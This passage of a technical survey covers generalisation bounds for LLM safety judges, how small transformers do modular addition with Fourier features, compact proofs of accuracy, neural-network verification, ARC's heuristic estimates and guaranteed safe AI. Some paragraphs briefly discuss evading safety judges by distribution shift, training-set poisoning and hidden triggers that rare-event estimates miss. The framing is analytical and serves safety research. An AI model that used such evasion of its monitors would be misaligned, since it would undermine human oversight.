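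The tightest bounds are for small changes to an existing model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that check whether another model's answers are safe. In one judge with 8 billion weights in 32 layers, they trained only one number per layer. These 32 numbers take 80 bits to store, at 2 bits each plus a shared 16-bit scale. With 10,000 labelled examples, the simple formula gives a penalty of 5.4 percentage points, ignoring a few bits of overhead. Across five judges and four datasets, the size of the change affected the bounds more than the size of the model did.

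The other 8 billion weights do not weaken the guarantee because they were fixed before the labelled examples arrived. Someone has to check this premise, because the proof no longer applies if the original training included any of those examples.

### Certificate or explanation

A bound used as a certificate should be compared with simply testing the network. Testing on 10,000 held-out examples limits the test error to within 1.2 percentage points of the measured error, with 95% confidence, and doesn't require compressing anything. Lamb and colleagues make the best practical case for bounds, which rests on a real but modest advantage: labelled safety data are scarce, and a bound lets engineers train on all of them.

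Gastpar and colleagues regard a held-out test as a measurement after the fact, and expect a bound to provide a theory that predicts when learning will work. The bounds for language models only partly meet that standard. They prove that a network which fits its data and has a short description will generalise, which rules out the idea that these models merely memorise. But applying them requires training the network first and then measuring how far it compresses. An explanation would have to derive the short description from the training process. Finzi and colleagues admit that their argument does not explain why the complexity is low, and their estimate from the training curve assumes the scaling law. The 2023 work by Lotfi and colleagues found that larger models were more compressible but also did not establish why.

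These bounds favour short programs, the same preference that Ebtekar and colleagues proposed as a premise about the world. The bounds are valid whether or not that premise is true, but they can be small only when short descriptions fit the data, so a small bound is evidence that natural data have this kind of regularity. A small bound also changes the question from why networks generalise to why gradient descent finds networks that compress well. This seems like progress, since the new question is about training alone.

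### When the inputs change

A bound limits the average error over the source, so errors on rare inputs can still be large. Suppose a classifier of street photographs has an error of 1%, and 1% of the photographs were taken at night. It could be wrong about every night photograph. If someone then uses it where half the photographs were taken at night, its error could be 50%, and the original guarantee would still hold.

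More generally, if no input becomes more than r times as likely as before and the correct labels stay the same, the error can grow by at most a factor of r. In the example, r is 50. If the new source produces a kind of input that the old one never did, r is infinite and the guarantee disappears. To use this rule, one must also know something about how the new source differs from the old one, and generalisation bounds were meant to avoid that sort of assumption.

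Lamb and colleagues state that their certificate applies only while the monitored model, its instructions, its way of choosing tokens and the mix of prompts all stay the same. Any change that alters the distribution requires a new calculation. The examples may include attacks, provided that later attacks come from the same distribution. That condition is hard to meet for a safety judge, because attackers who learn what it blocks will try something else.

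Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier has a test error of 0.004% on randomly drawn inputs, but an attacker who knows the training set can raise the error to 100% by reversing the noise in each training example. Each altered example is an ordinary input when taken alone.

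## Networks trained on arithmetic: deriving the learned algorithm and proving its accuracy

For some small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have identified the algorithm that the weights carry out, which a bound on average error calculated from a sample doesn't reveal. They have also derived much of that algorithm from the rules of training and proved how often particular trained networks are right. Arithmetic suits this work because correct answers are exactly defined and, for small numbers, there are few enough inputs to list.

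### Clock arithmetic and late generalisation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2.

In 2022 Alethea Power and others reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this could fit every training example, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalise. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer, using modulus 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, and used every training pair at each step. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

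The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses dropped together, with no delay between them.

### Adding numbers with waves

When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it adds by rotation. It represents a number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which give the position of a clock hand turned through the angle ωa. Here ω = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together, which adds the angles:

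cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

A similar identity gives sin(ω(a + b)). For each possible answer c, the last layer combines the sine and cosine into cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other answer. The network adds these values across several frequencies to get its score for c.

The table uses modulus 7 to show why several frequencies help. Distance is the number of steps around the clock from c to the right answer.

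| Distance | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the nearest wrong answer scores only 0.38 below the correct one. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores 3.5 below it. The sum is the same for all wrong answers because the seven waves from k = 0 to k = 6 add up to zero at any wrong answer. The wave for k = 0 is always 1, so the other six add up to −1. These six form three equal pairs, and the three frequencies include one wave from each pair, so their sum is −0.5.

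Modulus 113 has 56 such frequencies, but the network relied on only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score only 0.0015 less than the right one.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. The last result is the most convincing, because it shows that the network's performance does not depend on the parts of the scores that the account leaves out.

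Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could also watch it form. The waves built up gradually between about step 1,400 and step 9,400 while the test loss hardly moved, similar to the steady progress during a flat loss seen with hidden parities. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped. But they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the drop would come.

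### Why training would favour waves

Many other settings of the weights also give correct sums, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the waves. One explanation uses the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores. An example with margin m adds roughly e^(−m) to the loss. If all the scores grow tenfold, an example whose margin was 1 adds about 22,000 times as much as one whose margin was 2, so late in training the loss depends almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margins.

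Daniel Soudry and others proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction that maximizes the smallest margin for weights of a given size. In 2019 Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a weaker version of this result for networks in which scaling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed power of the scaling factor. They showed that the weights approach a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, but a direction can meet those conditions without having the largest margin.

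In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the form of the largest-margin solution. Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. Each neuron has a weight u(a) for each value a of the first number, v(b) for each value b of the second and w(c) for each possible answer c. It adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the score of c.

The proof first replaces the smallest margin with the average margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. The average is never below the smallest margin, so its highest possible value is an upper bound on the smallest margin. The average is also easier to handle because it is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons.

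Splitting a neuron's weights into waves turns its contribution into a sum over frequencies. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, one each from u, v and w. If the sum of squared weights is fixed, the contribution is largest when all the weight is in one frequency. Dividing that sum equally between two frequencies would give 2 × (1/2)^1.5, or about 71%, of the maximum. So in the best network, each neuron's input and output weights share one frequency.

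Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the product 2u(a)v(b), which contains a wave with angle ω(a + b). Multiplying by w(c) gives the useful wave cos(ω(a + b − c)) along with several useless ones. If the phase of w equals the sum of the phases of u and v, the useful wave is the same for every neuron, while the useless ones depend on the phases. Summing over neurons with suitably spread phases then cancels the useless waves and keeps the useful one.

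Reaching the ceiling requires every wrong answer to be equally far behind the correct one. The sum column of the table for modulus 7 shows that combining all the frequencies in equal amounts achieves this. Morwani and colleagues prove that any largest-margin network must use every frequency.

The result depends on these premises:

- The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, at least 4(p − 1) of them for modulus p.
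- The training data include every possible pair.
- Training adds a vanishingly small penalty based on the cube of each neuron's total weight length.
- Training finds the lowest value of the penalised loss.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks under the first three premises. The networks came close to the predicted margin, and almost all the weight in each neuron was at one frequency. When they used ordinary neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero, and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the dominant frequency typically held about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights. Only experiments support the fourth premise. Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem uses the ordinary measure of weight size and doesn't guarantee the largest margin.

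The theorem's unusual penalty grows with the cube of a neuron's weights, as does a squaring neuron's output, so a network can spread a frequency over many neurons without increasing the penalty. A penalty on squared weights favours fewer, larger neurons. This difference may partly explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used 5 frequencies when the theorem would require all 56, though the transformer's architecture and training data differed too. The theorem therefore explains why a network would use waves, but not which waves a particular transformer will use. It also can't explain grokking, because a network trained on every pair has no new pairs to generalise to.

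Morwani and colleagues applied the same method to hidden parities, where the largest-margin network gives equal weight to each hidden bit and none to the others.

### The order in which the waves appear

The margin argument describes where training ends, and Kunin and colleagues also derived the path to it, using their method of dormant and active neurons. They represent each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern with p entries. While the neurons are still tiny, each turns towards the strongest frequency in the pattern. Six neurons with that frequency are enough to learn it exactly. The remaining dormant neurons then turn towards the next strongest.

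In one experiment with modulus 20, the pattern contained three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls in stages to 1.56, 0.31 and zero. The minimum time needed to learn a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength multiplies that time by eight. A network of 18 neurons followed the predicted sequence closely.

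This derivation assumes that the network has squaring neurons, starts with weights close to zero, and trains on all possible input pairs by gradient flow on squared error. It also assumes that the neurons for one frequency become active together, and that the method agrees with gradient flow. That agreement remains unproven for this network.

Nanda and colleagues represented each number as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector contains every frequency at equal strength, so the order in which the network learns the frequencies must depend on its initial weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives equations that suggest how. Apart from small error terms, the output weights at each frequency grow at a rate proportional to the square of the input weights' amplitude at that frequency. A frequency that starts slightly stronger in a neuron can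 therefore outgrow the others.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the derivation from pairs to longer sequences, and from clock arithmetic to any finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. Instead of waves, the network learns the group's irreducible representations, which describe the operations as matrices that cannot be broken into smaller independent blocks. It learns them one at a time, in an order that depends on the encoding. If the encoding treats them all alike, the network learns those with smaller matrices first. This preference is stronger for longer sequences and only slight for pairs, which may be why it was hard to detect in earlier experiments on pairs.

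A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially more neurons as the sequence gets longer. To add m numbers at once, a neuron raises the sum of its inputs to the power m. Only the term that contains all m inputs is useful, and isolating it takes about 2ᵐ neurons. For modulus 7, Marchetti and colleagues' formula gives 18 neurons for two numbers and 16,896 for ten. Results from 2,205 training runs with different moduli, widths and lengths were consistent with this growth.

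A deeper network could use fewer neurons by combining the numbers two at a time. Adding eight numbers this way takes three rounds. A recurrent network, which reads the sequence one number at a time, needs no more neurons for longer sequences. Marchetti and colleagues constructed weights that add the numbers in these ways but did not prove that gradient descent finds them. They saw some of the expected structure in trained recurrent networks.

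None of these derivations covers the transformer in which Nanda and colleagues found the waves. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully explaining how transformers perform modular addition is still challenging, particularly in theory. Other operations may be even harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with.

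### Proving how often one network is right

Understanding a network's algorithm can also help prove facts about that network, regardless of how training produced it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

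The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. For the input 10, 59, 60, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 60 and 23% to 59, so the network outputs 60.

A network that reads four symbols, each drawn from a set of 64, has 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can prove its accuracy by checking them all. This proof is exact and requires no understanding of the network. But each added position multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and ten positions would allow more than 10¹⁸.

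To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues designed 102 strategies. Each consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem guarantees that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this form, so running the calculation on one network's weights gives a proven minimum accuracy for that network. The next table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
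|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify one part further and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy works because an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. If the network is right whenever the smaller numbers are all the same, it is also right when they differ. A few hundred thousand cases then cover all 16.8 million inputs, and the calculation is about four million times shorter.

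The later strategies avoid checking even these cases by assuming the worst about each part of the network separately, which loses information about how the parts vary together. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but the separate worst cases, 0 and −10, add up to −10. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to identify a shared, predictable portion of one part, and moved it into the other before taking the worst cases. This recovered some of the loss.

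Small errors that follow no known pattern are a harder problem. If an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms of size 0.01 with unknown signs, and the signs are unrelated, the terms typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 100. In the transformers, simplifying each of several matrices before multiplying them produced a proven error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the bound became vacuous. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

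The proofs can also be used to grade explanations. One family of proof strategies assumes that attention depends only on the size of each number, and these gave tighter bounds for networks where that was closer to true. However, the proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about the networks, and nobody found a much shorter way to handle the copying step. If an estimate is enough, testing 10,000 random inputs takes far less computation than checking all of them. It takes more than the shorter proofs, but usually gives a closer estimate of accuracy. A proof adds certainty and a list of inputs the network is guaranteed to get right.

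These transformers also lack the layers of neurons that hold much of a normal transformer's weights. Later in 2024, Chun Hei Yip, Gross and others studied such a layer in networks trained on modular addition. They described it as estimating an integral by adding up rectangles, one per neuron, and used this description to seek bounds that take far less computation than checking every pair of inputs.

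### Formal verification

Engineers have used formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification, on software and computer chips for decades. In 2017 Guy Katz and others proved that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete when the neurons replace negative inputs with zero. Each such neuron is either on or off, and the network is linear once we know which, so a proof may have to consider every combination. Like the results on the hardness of training, this theorem is about the worst case. Katz and his colleagues tested a verification method on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. They could still prove useful properties because most combinations never occur for the inputs in question.

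Modern verifiers first calculate a range of values for every neuron. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the question into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, and repeats the process. Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2024 it had eight teams, and the tasks included collision avoidance, image classifiers, small transformers for images and VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights.

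These properties are usually much narrower than Gross and colleagues' bounds, which cover all possible inputs. A typical one is that changing each pixel of one particular photograph by no more than a tiny amount will not alter the network's label. The proof covers only a small region around that photograph.

Proving that a language model is accurate or safe requires a formal specification of which outputs are acceptable, which a faster verifier can't supply. The specification takes one line for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but "harmless" has no agreed formal definition, partly because harm depends on facts outside the text. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else. An engineer could define "harmless" as whatever a second network accepts, but a proof would then guarantee only that the second network accepts the output, and that network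 may be mistaken.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' study, hopes to avoid the problem of accumulating errors by giving up certainty. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic estimates, which treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 unexplained terms above, the estimate is a total of about 1 rather than 100. If someone then shows that many of the signs agree, the estimate changes. Mathematicians reason like this when they predict, without proof, how common certain patterns of prime numbers are.

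This resembles the accurate averages that Simon and colleagues want from a theory of training, but here the average is over inputs to one trained network. ARC is especially interested in behaviour too rare to appear in testing. If a model does something disastrous on one in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly miss it, but a widely used model may receive billions of inputs.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested ways of estimating the probability that a small language model outputs a particular token, when that token is too rare for ordinary sampling. One approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated it. The other searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. Both were better than ordinary sampling. The search was better than the extrapolation, although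 the extrapolation was closer to ARC's aim of reasoning from the model's structure.

Even tiny networks have structure that is difficult to understand fully. In early 2026 ARC released a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They also put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but did not fully understand it.

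A heuristic estimate can also be badly wrong if it leaves out a correlation. Suppose a network misbehaves only when 30 particular bits of its input are all 1. If the bits are assumed to be independent and random, the estimated chance of misbehaviour is about one in a billion, which is far too low if an attacker often sets all 30 together. A proof would avoid this error if its specification covered the attacker's inputs. Heuristic estimates therefore seem better suited to accidental noise than to deliberately hidden behaviour, unless researchers learn to detect the hidden structure first.

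### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a broader plan called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model. Each part can vary in strength, so the certificate could be a complete proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

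The plan doesn't require proofs about billions of weights. For instance, an AI system could propose a controller design together with a proof that the controller keeps a power grid within safe limits. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and engineers would not need to know how the AI system found the design. This avoids the difficulty that made Gross and colleagues' short proofs loose, because the design can be simpler than the network that produced it.

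Critics doubt the other two parts. Even a valid proof may give no protection if it is based on a wrong model. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that nobody has models good enough to give strong guarantees about most of the threats people worry about. For example, proving that a new molecule will not harm anyone would require a reliable model of the human body and detailed measurements of the people exposed to it.

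Supporters can reply that a model can be incomplete as long as its assumptions are cautious, as when an engineer assumes a heavier load than a bridge will ever carry. This works where people know which quantities matter and can set safe limits for them, as with bridges, chips and power grids. It doesn't work for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody can write down a cautious limit on what those people might do with its answers. The proposal is therefore most credible for systems that act only through outputs a verifier can check, and restricting a system to such outputs would rule out many current uses of AI.
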